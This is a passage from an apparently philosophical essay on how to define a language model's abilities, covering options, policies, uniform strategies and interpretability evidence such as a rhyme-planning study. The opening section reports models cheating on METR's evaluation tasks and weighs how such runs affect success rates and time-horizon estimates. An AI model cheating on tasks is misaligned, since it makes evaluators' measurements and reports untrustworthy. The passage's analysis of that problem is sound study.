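| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0.36 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
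| Discarded | 0.60 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 0.76 | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

Discarding the cheating runs gives the model's success rate when it works honestly, which is 0.60 in the example. Scoring them as failures still counts cheating as one of the things the model does with an attempt, but gives it no credit, so the 0.36 is the share of all runs that produce an honest solution. The lower rate is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the model as it is. The higher rate seems better at first for judging whether honest work is an option that would succeed.

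As with refusals, though, the higher rate overstates the model's ability if it cheats mostly on the tasks it would otherwise fail. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which are the most informative for estimating a long time horizon. This is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

A better way to exclude cheating would be to fix the environment and rerun the tasks. With the cheating action removed, the model has to do something else, and the evaluator sees whether that succeeds. In the example, if honest work would have failed in all 40 cheating runs, the repaired test would give 0.36. If it would have succeeded as often as in the other runs, the test would give 0.60. The two scoring rules amount to different guesses about what would have happened in those runs.

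METR believes that the prompts in an evaluation scaffold and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. If c is the share of runs with cheating and h is the success rate in honest runs, the three rules give h(1 − c) when cheating counts as failure, h when runs with cheating are excluded, and h(1 − c) + c when cheating counts as success. A scaffold that discouraged cheating could raise the first figure and lower the third without making the model any better at honest work.

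## Policies as options

An AI system can't book a flight or win an unfamiliar game with a single command. The right next command depends on what the software returned after the last one, so the system needs a way of responding to each result. Suppose a task on a phone has ten steps, and before each step there is an even chance that a pop-up window covers the screen. A list of commands written in advance fits only one pattern of pop-ups, so it works in 1 run out of 1,024 on average. The rule "close the pop-up if there is one, then take the next step" works every time. A policy is a complete set of such rules, which makes it a natural candidate for an option.

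Nadathur (2020), in *Causal dependence in ability and actuality*, gives an analysis of "can" much like the act conditional analysis, but describes the available action as a strategy. Her example is Tara, a beginner at golf who misses most of her shots but once happens to hit a hole in one. Tara had no strategy for doing this, so the lucky shot doesn't show that she has the ability to do it.

### One model, one policy

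A model with fixed parameters and a fixed decoding procedure has exactly one policy. If whole policies are options, the model therefore has only one option. Asking whether some option would succeed is then the same as asking how often the model does succeed, so the analysis equates ability with actual performance.

Performance also needs a set of situations to average over. Let d(x) be the share of situations of type x, and let s(π, x) be the probability that the policy π succeeds in them. The overall success rate is

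J(π) = Σ d(x) s(π, x), summed over every type of situation x

Ren and colleagues train agents to maximise a quantity of this form, the expected reward over a distribution of tasks. They assume that this distribution doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so J depends partly on something outside the model.

In the three-digit case, suppose that 30% of users ask for step-by-step work and the other 70% send only the question. The model's success rate is

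0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194

or 19.4%, and it can't answer. If 90% of users asked for step-by-step work, the rate would be 0.542 and it could. The policy is the same in both cases, including what it would do with prompts that these users never send. But J gives those prompts a weight of zero, so an excellent response to a prompt that nobody types adds nothing to the model's ability.

Sampling doesn't give the model any more policies, because the probabilities of the different tokens are part of the one it has.

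Nadathur's definition of causal sufficiency makes the difficulty more precise. An event C is sufficient for a result E, relative to a background situation, if the background doesn't settle whether C happens and doesn't lead to E on its own, but does lead to E once C is added. If the background includes the model's parameters and decoding procedure, it already settles which policy the model follows. Following that policy is then not something we could add to the background, so it can't be a strategy in this sense.

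Jaster's success view also defines ability as a proportion, so someone who likes it might accept the result. But Jaster counts only situations in which the agent intends to do the thing in question, which lets her distinguish inability from unwillingness. J has no such restriction, so a model that answers every question correctly when it tries, but refuses four in five, has a J of 0.20 and counts as unable to answer.

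A person, like a model, has just one complete pattern of dispositions at a given moment, which covers what she would do in every circumstance, but nobody concludes that she has only one option. Her options are smaller things, such as opening a door or phoning a friend, and her overall pattern determines which of them she takes. We can also find more than one policy for a model in at least three ways: by looking for smaller policies within the large one, by varying the context in which the model runs, or, most drastically, by training it further.

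### Partial policies inside the model

Reinforcement learning has had a formal theory of such smaller policies since the 1990s, and its name for them happens to be "options". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, wanted a single term for simple actions, such as a muscle twitch, and extended ones, such as travelling to a distant city. They defined an option as a triple

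⟨I, π, β⟩

where I is the *initiation set*, the states in which the option may start, π is a policy to follow while it runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option runs as follows:

1. In a state that belongs to I, the agent selects the option.
2. The option's policy π picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
3. The option stops with probability β(s). Otherwise, π picks another action.
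4. When the option stops, the agent selects a new one from those whose initiation sets contain the current state.

Their example is *open-the-door*. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. Its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. A simple action is an option that always stops after one step. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the framework as the most widely used formalism for temporally extended actions.

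An option is available in the states in its initiation set, however likely the agent is to select it there. In Sutton and colleagues' framework, an agent has a *policy over options*, which assigns a probability to each option available in a state, and an option with probability zero is still available. This avoids the problem with Harding and Sharadin's footnote, where they measured an action's availability by its probability and so confused what a model could do with what it tends to do. It also explains how an agent with a single policy can have several options. The agent's one policy over options determines one policy over simple actions, but it selects from the set of options available in each state.

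The three-digit model could have an option called *work-it-out*. The option can start whenever the text ends with a question of the right kind. Its policy is to write what the model would write if asked for step-by-step work, and it stops once the model has given a final number. With this option in the set, the model can achieve a success rate of 0.60, whatever share of users ask for working. Sutton and colleagues also allow options that stop after a set time, which would allow for a limit on the length of the working.

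An initiation set is a weaker condition than the availability philosophers have in mind. It specifies where an option may begin, not whether the agent has any reason to think the option will lead to the goal. Lizzie's "press button seven" can start whenever she is at the console. Researchers also restrict initiation sets for practical reasons. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) mentions that the set can be read as an option's "affordance", meaning whether the agent can start it in a given state, but also recommends smaller sets because they leave fewer options to consider and so save computation. The agent could have started an option excluded for that reason. Other researchers drop the condition altogether. *The Termination Critic* (2019), like other work of its time, lets every option start in every state for simplicity. Under that convention, *open-the-door*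 would be available in an open field.

A more serious problem is that anyone can divide a policy into options just by defining them. Being able to define *work-it-out* is no evidence that anything in a model corresponds to it, since an observer could just as easily define an option that writes 417.

What is needed is evidence that the pieces exist in the model before an observer names them.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found such evidence in small models trained on movement instead of language (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They recorded expert agents visiting coloured locations in a certain order, in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot. They trained networks to predict the agents' next actions and observations, without labels for where the agents were going. In the grid world, a simple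 classifier could still identify the current destination from the network's internal activity, and its confidence rose as the agent moved.

The team next tested whether they could control behaviour with this structure. For each destination, they built a *controller*, a small adjustment to the activity in the middle of the network. While a controller was on, the network produced all the movements needed to reach that destination. Switching the controllers on in the right order solved most of a set of new tasks with longer routes and unfamiliar orders, without changing the network's own parameters.

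In these tests the researchers knew the destinations and switched the controllers themselves. They therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce controllers and decide when to change them, without labels for the destinations. A gate between 0 and 1 determined how far each new controller replaced the old one. The gate learned to stay near 0 for long stretches and jump to 1 when the agent changed destination, so the metacontroller had learned a stopping rule. When the researchers instead trained both networks together, the gate usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that the division into destinations came from the first network's earlier training rather than from the metacontroller.

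These partial policies have two of the three parts of an option, a policy and a stopping rule, but no explicit initiation set. The predicting network also didn't select them well by itself. When it sampled actions one at a time, it repeated sequences from its training and completed a new task about once in a million tries. Standard reinforcement learning on its outputs failed, but training a policy to choose among the controllers succeeded. The frozen network could carry out each part of the route, but it needed this additional policy to put the parts in order. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that they used controlled environments, and they had built the tasks out of destinations. The result doesn't show that a large language model contains an option like *work-it-out*, but it gives some reason to take the idea literally.

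### Policies reached through context

If we fix the first part of the history as some text c, the rest of the model's policy is itself a policy:

π_c(y | h) = π(y | c, h)

Here h is whatever comes after c, and y is the next output. One model therefore contains as many conditioned policies as there are possible texts c, though many of them behave alike. In the three-digit case, the policy succeeds at a rate of 0.60 when c is an instruction to work step by step, and 0.02 when c is empty. The single policy's rate of 0.194 is a weighted average of these two, so dividing it into conditioned policies can only make the verdict more generous, as adding any other option would.

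When a user writes c, this proposal amounts to treating prompts as options, and it has the same problems with prompts that supply answers or complete methods. But c may also be a history that the model has partly produced. An agent that has spent an hour exploring a program, and still has its notes and the program's output in its context, follows a different conditioned policy from one that has just started, even though its parameters haven't changed.

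On this view, we can reasonably say that an agent became able to do something during a task. Suppose it succeeds at an operation with probability 0.1 at the start and 0.8 after reading the manual. If it reads the manual when left alone, then "read the manual, then do the operation" is a single course of behaviour that succeeds with probability of about 0.8, so the agent was able to do the operation from the start, given enough time. If a person has to paste the manual in, the agent gains the ability only when that happens.

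### Policies reached by further training

Changing the parameters gives a much wider range of policies. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, produces a new model. They think tuning an old model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. So on their view, a tuned variant is not one of the original model's options, and the variant's successes count towards its own abilities rather than the original's.

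They do accept those successes as indirect evidence about the original model. If a model learns to do X with a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training, it could probably do X already. They suggest that a short round of fine-tuning might replace a long search for the right prompt, and that the computation it takes might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. In the three-digit case, a little training might teach the model to write out its working unasked. That would raise its overall success rate from 0.194 to 0.60, and it would be natural to say that the training had changed a habit without changing the model's skill at the questions.

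Counting a system's trained variants among its options would credit it with far too many abilities unless something limited the training. A network with random parameters would count as able to do whatever networks of its design can learn to do. People ordinarily distinguish being able to do something from being able to learn it, since someone who could learn Finnish in two years can't speak it now.

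An older experiment shows that even a tight limit on training leaves a problem. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, took small transformers with random parameters and trained only the *embeddings*, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the *unembedding*, which turns the network's final state into scores for the next token. The table gives median accuracy on test questions over ten random starts. Width is the length of the lists of numbers inside the network. The LSTM is an older kind of network, and all its parameters were trained.

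| Task | Random transformer, width 1,024 | Random transformer, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding a marked item in a sequence | 100% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 53.0% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the wide random networks could in a sense already do these tasks, and lacked only a suitable way to encode the inputs and outputs. This is hard to accept as a claim about ability. Before the embeddings were in place, a random network would have output noise when given a sum, however the question was worded. A better description is that a wide random network contains so many different computations that training can usually find one to use.

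Harding and Sharadin's criterion doesn't strictly apply to this case, because it compares the resources needed for tuning with those used in the original training, and a random network has had no original training. The experiment still casts doubt on inferring that a system already had an ability because the ability was easy to train. If a language model learns to add after a few hours of tuning, it may have been able to add already, or its design may make adding easy to learn. Giving a random network the same tuning would help to separate these explanations, much as trying a weaker model helps to show how much a prompt or scaffold contributes.

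The inference is safer when a task depends on a large store of facts. In another test, Zhong and Andreas had narrower networks memorise arbitrary associations between numbers. A fully trained transformer memorised 80.5% of them. One with random weights, in which only the embeddings were trained, memorised 4.5%, although the embeddings made up about 40% of its parameters. Training of this kind can't put much information into a network. So if an equally light method got a language model to state thousands of obscure facts that were not in the tuning data, the facts must have come from the original model.

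### Strategies and what an agent can tell apart

None of these three sources of policies rules out "output the right answer" as a policy. As a description of behaviour, it is perfectly clear, and anything that followed it would always succeed. Lizzie has a similar strategy for her hundred buttons, "press the winning button". Logicians who study action and knowledge exclude such strategies by requiring them to be *uniform*. Write s ~ s′ when the agent can't tell the situations s and s′ apart. A strategy σ is uniform if

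σ(s) = σ(s′) whenever s ~ s′

so it must prescribe the same act in situations that are alike to the agent.

There are a hundred situations that Lizzie might be in, one for each button that could be the winner, and they all look the same to her. "Press the winning button" prescribes button seven in one of them and button twelve in another, so it isn't uniform. "Press button seven" is uniform, and it happens to win. Uniformity alone is therefore not enough, and the strategy must also succeed in every situation that the agent can't rule out. The order of "some" and "every" then makes a large difference:

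- Some act wins in the actual situation. This is true of Lizzie, because pressing seven wins.
- In every situation she can't rule out, some act or other wins. This is also true, because she knows that one of the buttons is the winner.
- Some single act wins in every situation she can't rule out. This is false, because each button wins in only one of the hundred.

*Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *causal* from *epistemic* ability, and Lizzie has only the causal kind. The distinction closely matches the objective and subjective readings that Mandelkern and colleagues give to "can". On the standard analysis that Duijf and colleagues discuss, an agent has epistemic ability when there is an available *action type* that the agent knows will guarantee the result. An action type is a repeatable kind of act, such as pressing button seven, rather than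 one particular pressing.

Types matter because uniformity requires the "same act" in different situations. If pressing the winning button counted as a single type, Lizzie would know of a type that guarantees the prize, and the analysis would fail. So a type has to be a kind of act she can carry out without first finding out which button wins. Researchers disagree about whether the logic needs types at all. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) reports that John Horty and Eric Pacuit used three puzzles to argue that no logical theory of obligation, knowledge and action can do without them. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca object that Horty and Pacuit's own solution has serious technical drawbacks. Duijf and colleagues later showed that a system without types can reproduce the analyses of epistemic ability that use them.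 Either way, anyone applying the idea to a language model must decide when two outputs in different situations are the same act.

The guesser in the three-digit case is like Lizzie. It picks its number without regard to the question, so every question is the same to it, and "output the right answer" isn't uniform. Randomising doesn't help. Suppose n situations are equally likely, the agent can't tell them apart, and a different answer is right in each. If the agent gives the i-th answer with probability qᵢ, its success rate is

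q₁/n + q₂/n + … + qₙ/n ≤ 1/n

because the probabilities add up to at most one. For the guesser, n is 1,000, so no strategy can beat 0.001 if all the answers are equally common. The bare-prompt model reaches 0.02, so its outputs must depend on the question. It does as well as a system that could narrow the thousand numbers down to fifty and then picked one of these at random. To reach the threshold of one half, such a system would have to narrow them down to two.

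It is less obvious what a language model can tell apart. Different questions are different inputs, and a policy depends only on the history of inputs and outputs, so requiring uniformity with respect to that history is too weak to exclude any policy. Suppose Lizzie's console displays a long multiplication, and the last two digits of the product give the number of the winning button. She can see that one multiplication differs from another, so "press the button given by the product" is uniform with respect to what she sees, but she can't win if she can't multiply. We could say that she can't tell two situations apart when she can't work out the relevant difference, but then the account of ability would rely on a prior ability to work things out, which is a version of the circularity that Kearl and Wallace complained of.

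We can avoid this with a behavioural definition, on which a system can't tell two questions apart if it gives every output the same probability after both. This excludes the strategy "output the right answer" for the guesser but not for the bare-prompt model, whose outputs vary with the question. The model carries out that strategy only once in fifty tries, so we shouldn't infer that it can answer. Uniformity limits the strategies that a system could follow given its information, and we still need a success rate to find out how well it follows them.

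What an agent can tell apart also depends on its memory. If wrong presses do no harm, Lizzie can win by pressing each button in turn, and this strategy is uniform as long as she remembers which button she pressed last. If she forgot each press at once, the console would always look the same to her, and a uniform strategy without randomness would have her press the same button forever. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) gets around this kind of forgetting with initiation sets, which make the available options depend on what the agent observes and on which option has just ended. If "press eight" could start only after "press seven", and so on, even a forgetful Lizzie would go through all the buttons. The scaffold that deleted a model's reasoning after every move in ARC-AGI-3 had the opposite effect, because it made histories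 that the model could otherwise have told apart look the same to it.

The same requirement applies to anyone who picks a policy on a model's behalf. A developer could train a thousand variants of the three-digit model, each of which always writes one particular number. One variant gives the right answer to each question, but a developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which variant to run. So "run the variant that is right" is not an option for the developer, just as "press the winning button" is not an option for Lizzie.

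## Which options a model could choose for itself

Lizzie clearly chooses which button to press, even though she can't pick out the winning one. It is less clear that a language model chooses anything. Users write most prompts and developers connect most tools, and the model might produce tokens, responses and policies without choosing them. If the ability in question is agentive, its options must be ones the model could take for itself. Philosophers seldom ask what makes something an agent's option. *Options as mentalia* (2026) points out that theories of intending, choosing and acting usually take a set of options as given.

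### Three accounts of options

In John Maier's theory, the basic relation is having an option, which holds between an agent and a type of act. He relies on our familiarity with situations in which someone has several things open to her and must decide, rather than defining the relation. In *The Analysis of Ability* (2022), he treats abilities as just regularities in an agent's options. Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, uses two examples to explain how an agent can have an option without the corresponding general ability, or the ability without the option. Rachel speaks Mandarin but doesn't have the option of speaking it while her mouth is numb from novocaine. A poor basketball player might have the option of sinking one free throw without having the general ability to sink free throws.

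On this view, a model's option would be a type of act, such as answering a question or calling a code tool. The model would have to be an agent, but Maier gives very few other conditions to test. In *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, a review of his book, Kikkert and Vetter list the only two principles he thinks govern options. The first is that if doing A is an option for an agent S, then it is possible that S does A. The second is that if S did A, then doing A was an option for S.

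Kikkert and Vetter find the second principle hard to combine with the idea that options are things we control. Someone who throws a dart at a board hits some exact point. By the principle, hitting that point was an option for her, even though she couldn't control exactly where the dart landed and had no reason to deliberate about it. The three-digit case has the same problem. Whenever the bare-prompt model happens to be right, answering correctly was an option on that run, and if the guesser is an agent, the same is true of its one lucky run in a thousand. Neither principle determines whether they also had that option on the runs they got wrong. So we can't work out from Maier's theory whether either of them had the option in the "suitable proportion" of circumstances that a general ability requires.

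Maier's notion of a *potentiality* is more useful here. Someone has the potentiality to do A if she could acquire the general ability to do A through a series of actions, each of which is an option for her. A person who could take classes and practise has the potentiality to speak Mandarin. But if a model's developers could train it to do something new, the model doesn't have even the potentiality to do it, unless it can start the training itself.

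In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, not ordinary actions outside the mind. In his example, which Schwarz quotes, Jane comes to a raging creek. She can in fact wade across, and this is the best thing she can do, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it is not true that she ought to cross. If her options are decisions, she can weigh the chance that deciding to cross would end badly. He defines an agent's options at a given time as a complete set of mutually exclusive decisions, each of which the agent is able to make.

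A model's options would then be things like deciding to work step by step or deciding to write a program. This would require something in the model to settle on a course before the model carries it out, and the model would have to be able to settle on a different one. The output alone can't show this, because the same text might come from a decision or from a habit that operates one token at a time.

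Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, rejects Hedden's reason for restricting options to decisions. Hedden wanted options to depend only on an agent's state of mind, so that two people in the same mental state would always have the same options. Koon combines this with the principle that nobody has an option she is unable to take, and derives an absurd result:

1. Any agent could have a mental duplicate who dies in the next instant, for example by lightning.
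2. Carrying out an option takes time, even if the option is only to make a decision, so the duplicate can't carry out any.
3. The duplicate therefore has no options.
4. If options depended only on mental states, the agent would have no options either, and neither would anyone else.

Koon keeps the link between options and ability, and concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the mind. This is what "external" means in his title, though mental acts can still be options. In another of his cases, a man's apparent options are to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, but an unseen guardian angel would alter his brain before he could decide to jump. The angel removes jumping from the man's options, but we can still criticise the man for buying the tickets.

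Koon's argument applies easily to software. Two copies of a model could have the same parameters, the same text so far and the same internal activity, but different options. One might be running on a server that is about to lose power, which leaves it with no options. Or the code interpreter connected to one copy might have silently crashed, so that the copy may still be able to decide to run a program but can't run one. So even a perfect understanding of a network's internals wouldn't be enough to list all its options.

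Koon proposes starting from the smallest units under an agent's conscious control, which in humans are typically single muscles or mental faculties. An option specifies what each unit will do over the next short interval, and a new set of options arises as soon as the agent can change her mind about any part. This produces a very large number of options, and Koon accepts that setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right.

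For a model that only writes text, the closest match is a single token. But nobody has shown that a model has conscious control over its tokens, or over anything else. If the control doesn't have to be conscious, the unit is the smallest piece of output that the model can change to suit its goal, which could be much longer than a token.

Hedden and Koon both use ability to limit options, so neither account can explain ability without presupposing it. Their accounts can still describe the few things an agent does directly, which an option account then uses to explain larger abilities. Maier instead explains ability by options, but leaves options unexplained.

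### What a model does when it writes

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether chatbots perform any *intentional actions*, meaning actions done for a reason. He gives them the benefit of the doubt by adopting Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this approach, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and no simpler feasible method works as well.

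Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, who married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. The chatbot replied that Balzac had not been in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride had been in Berdychiv too. It also said that an imaginary fan who wanted to see where Balzac had married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. He acknowledges that chatbots also make things up, and on another trial this one placed the wedding in Paris.

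Desires are harder to find. People inform and warn each other because they have needs that depend on cooperation. Frankish sees no need that a chatbot could satisfy by informing anyone. He compares the chatbot to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if its only desire is to play chess. A chatbot's only desire, he suggests, is to play the "chat game", in which a single player receives text and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would. On this view, its only intentional action is to make a move in the game, so it doesn't advise or warn anyone, even if people take its words that way.

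On Frankish's view, the natural options are textual responses, because those are the moves in the chat game. He also considers whether a model might be playing a game of predicting the next word. He says this interpretation is possible but would hardly help us predict anything, because we would have to credit the model with very detailed beliefs about sequences of words. The three-digit case fits the chat game well, since truthfulness is one of the game's rules and so a correct answer is a good move. "The model can give medical advice" would be false if it means that the model can perform the act of advising, although the model can write the same words a doctor would.

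Frankish credits people with richer desires than this because their speech is part of a much larger body of behaviour, most of it non-linguistic. A chatbot in 2024 had little behaviour of that kind, but a model that edits files and runs tests has more. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss such systems when they ask whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires. They see no reason to think that producing text is too limited to count as acting, because a person who lived entirely through text could still have goals.

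Goldstein and Levinstein take one piece of their evidence from experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. GPT-3 offered more as proposer after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change in this way, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking evidence, since these often write out a plan, follow it over many steps and revise it when something fails.

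Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. A user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a question can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each session produces a different agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. They conclude that the question remains open.

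The objection that someone else sets a model's goals is weaker against its having options than against its having desires. An employee who has to book a flight for her manager didn't choose the goal, but she still chooses how to reach it. Instability is a bigger problem. If trivial rewording changes which courses a model takes, it is hard to say which courses were open to it. One reply is that each session is a separate agent. The opening prompt would then help to create the agent, so it could hardly be one of that agent's options.

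### Ability without an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits abilities to agents and their actions. Speaking French therefore counts as an ability, but understanding French doesn't, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. The entry treats both "agent" and "action" as contested and probably vague, so a language model may be a borderline case. It also describes Helen Steward's more precise view that agents have powers they can exercise or not, even with everything up to that moment held fixed. A model that always picks its most probable next token has no such power, and sampling from the probabilities instead seems to add only noise.

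People say that steel is "able" to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. Maier suggests that they are taking Dennett's intentional stance towards the steel and speaking as if it had options. If the same applies to a model, "the model is able to answer" could be true whether or not the model is an agent, but we would still not know which options to imagine the model having.

Santorio does without options altogether. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, argues that "able" concerns causes, not agency, because we also say that coal is able to burn without smoke and that a patient is able to fight off a virus. "S is able to do A" requires, roughly, that some state of S is *causally sufficient* for A when the background circumstances are favourable. He illustrates this with an expert dart player, using four variables that are each 0 or 1: her intention to throw (I), a correct throwing movement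 (M), favourable circumstances such as no sudden gust (C), and a hit (T). For the expert,

M = I and T = min(C, M)

If C is 1, her intention guarantees a hit. A novice's intention doesn't, because chance also affects the movement.

Santorio makes this requirement a *presupposition*, something that must hold for the sentence to be either true or false. In every relevant possible situation in which S does A, a state of S must be sufficient for A. This explains why it sounds odd to say that someone is able to win a fair lottery, and equally odd to say that she is unable to. Likewise, the guesser in the three-digit case could give the right answer, but no state of the guesser would be sufficient for that, so it is neither able nor unable to do so.

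Under greedy decoding, the bare-prompt model counts as able to answer if the right number is always the most probable one. Sampling is harder to handle, because even the model with the code tool needs a favourable draw. We could treat an ordinary draw as part of the background, like the absence of wind. The model would then count as able with the code tool, which succeeds on 98 draws in 100, but not with the bare prompt, which succeeds on 2. But we would have to decide how common a draw must be to count as ordinary, and whether the prompt and the interpreter also belong to the background. Santorio's account may need no option set, but for a language model, choosing the background circumstances raises much the same questions.

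This account also makes it easy to count as able to do something on a single occasion. A program that always writes 417 is in a state sufficient for the right answer whenever the answer is 417, so it seems able to answer that question. It would not count as having a general ability to answer such questions, because it gets nearly all the others wrong. But Santorio treats claims about single occasions as basic and concentrates on those.

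### Evidence that a model selects

A language model computes a probability for every token, so in a weak sense it always represents alternatives. This can't be enough for selection, because the guesser also assigns probabilities to a thousand numbers. Better evidence of selection would be that a model represents at least two courses of action before it starts on either, and takes one because it serves the goal. If something then blocked that course, the model should switch to another that also serves the goal.

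Some of the best evidence comes from rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They traced how internal features influenced one another in a more readable approximation of the network, then tested the results by changing activity in the model itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this didn't rhyme.

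The result fits Hedden's account well, since something at the line break largely determines the last word before the model writes the line. It also supports the view that most tokens are means to an end, like the small movements of making tea, because the model chose the words in the middle of the line to suit its ending. We would expect the switch to "habit" if the model had a second suitable ending available.

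The experiment is weaker evidence that the model compared the two words and picked the better one. The model might choose "rabbit" only because that word's feature is more active, and the success with "green" shows that it will also write towards a word that doesn't rhyme. The approximation used to study the model may also miss important mechanisms, and it gave the researchers a satisfying picture of only a minority of the prompts they tried. Planning one line of verse is also very different from choosing between methods of solving a problem.

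Evidence that a model represents its situation does not show that it selects among options. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. A classifier given only the network's internal activity could identify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network also played legal moves equally well in games whose openings were absent from its training. So it apparently kept track of the board. But it had learned to continue lists of moves, and tracking the board helps with that whether or not the network ever chooses a move in order to win.

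Behaviour could provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a model receives only questions, with no advice on how to answer them. If it answers at once, it is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 2% of the time on hard ones. If it works through a hard question first, it is right 60% of the time. One model works through half of the questions of each kind, and another works through 5% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones. On the hard questions, their success rates are

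0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571

The second model writes out its working where that helps, as it would if it were choosing a method. But it may only have learned that certain questions usually come with working. To test this, a tester should change which method is best. For example, the tester could connect a code tool that returns wrong results and see whether the model goes back to working by hand once it discovers the errors. If it does so in many unfamiliar set-ups, and researchers also find that it represents both methods internally before it starts, it is much harder to argue that the model is only following a habit.

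### The candidates compared

The table applies the four tests to the five candidates. It assumes for now that a model can perform acts at all.

| Candidate | Performance | Information | Accident | Triviality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | Pass | Pass only if the choice of token follows the question | Often fail under sampling | Fail if every possible token counts |
| Whole responses | Pass | Pass | Pass if the reasoning is sound | Pass for one response, fail for very many |
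| Prompts | Fail unless the model writes them | Pass if the writer fixes them in advance | Pass if they work on many new questions | Fail without restrictions |
| Scaffolds | Fail for connecting a tool, pass for using it | Pass if the model's commands suit the question | Pass if no answers have leaked | Fail if the scaffold does the work |
| Policies | Pass for partial policies, fail for trained variants | Pass if the model can tell when to use them | Pass if they succeed reliably | Fail if any describable policy counts |

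*Tokens* pass the performance test if we count the decoding procedure as part of the model. In the three-digit case, the bare-prompt model seldom picks the right token, so its choice usually fails the information test. When it does pick the right one, that is due in large part to the random draw. Most tokens in a long text aren't right or wrong on their own, so the information test hardly applies to them.

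*Responses* do better, provided that "answer the question" counts as one option and not a million different strings. Even the guesser passes the information test, almost too easily, because answering is the right thing to do whatever the question is. The guesser's success rate of 0.001 excludes it. The accident test still matters, because a response can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out.

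Prompts don't count as options a model could choose for itself, mainly because someone else usually writes them. Even a good prompt then passes the information test because of what its writer knows, rather than what the model knows.

With *scaffolds*, the model's options are the commands it can send, not the tools a developer connects. If a tool crashes, the model loses the options that depend on it.

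Partial *policies* are the most promising kind of policy, because a model has only one complete policy and usually can't start its own training. A model could start a partial policy such as "work through the question, then answer" by itself, in the situations where it helps. To pass the triviality test, though, the policy must correspond to something in the model, not only to an observer's description.

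An option therefore seems best understood as a course of action that the model can start from its current input and carry through by itself. It may take up part of a response, a whole response or several responses with tool calls between them. In the three-digit case, a model that receives only the question might have the options of answering at once (0.02), working through it (0.60) and, if a tool is connected, writing a program (0.98). The model can answer the question if either of the last two options is really open to it. If it works through questions only when a user asks it to, we have much less reason to think that it can choose that option for itself.

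People who disagree about agency will also disagree about the performance test. Someone who denies that models are agents will say that all five candidates fail the test, and that a model can answer only in the sense that a lift can carry freight. Frankish would say that responses pass because they are moves in the chat game. On Hedden's view, a course of action counts as an option only if the model can decide on it, so evidence like the rhyme study matters a great deal. Maier would need to know only that the model is an agent and has the option. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disputes to much older disagreements about language and cognition, and argues that progress will often require new evidence as well as clearer philosophical commitments.
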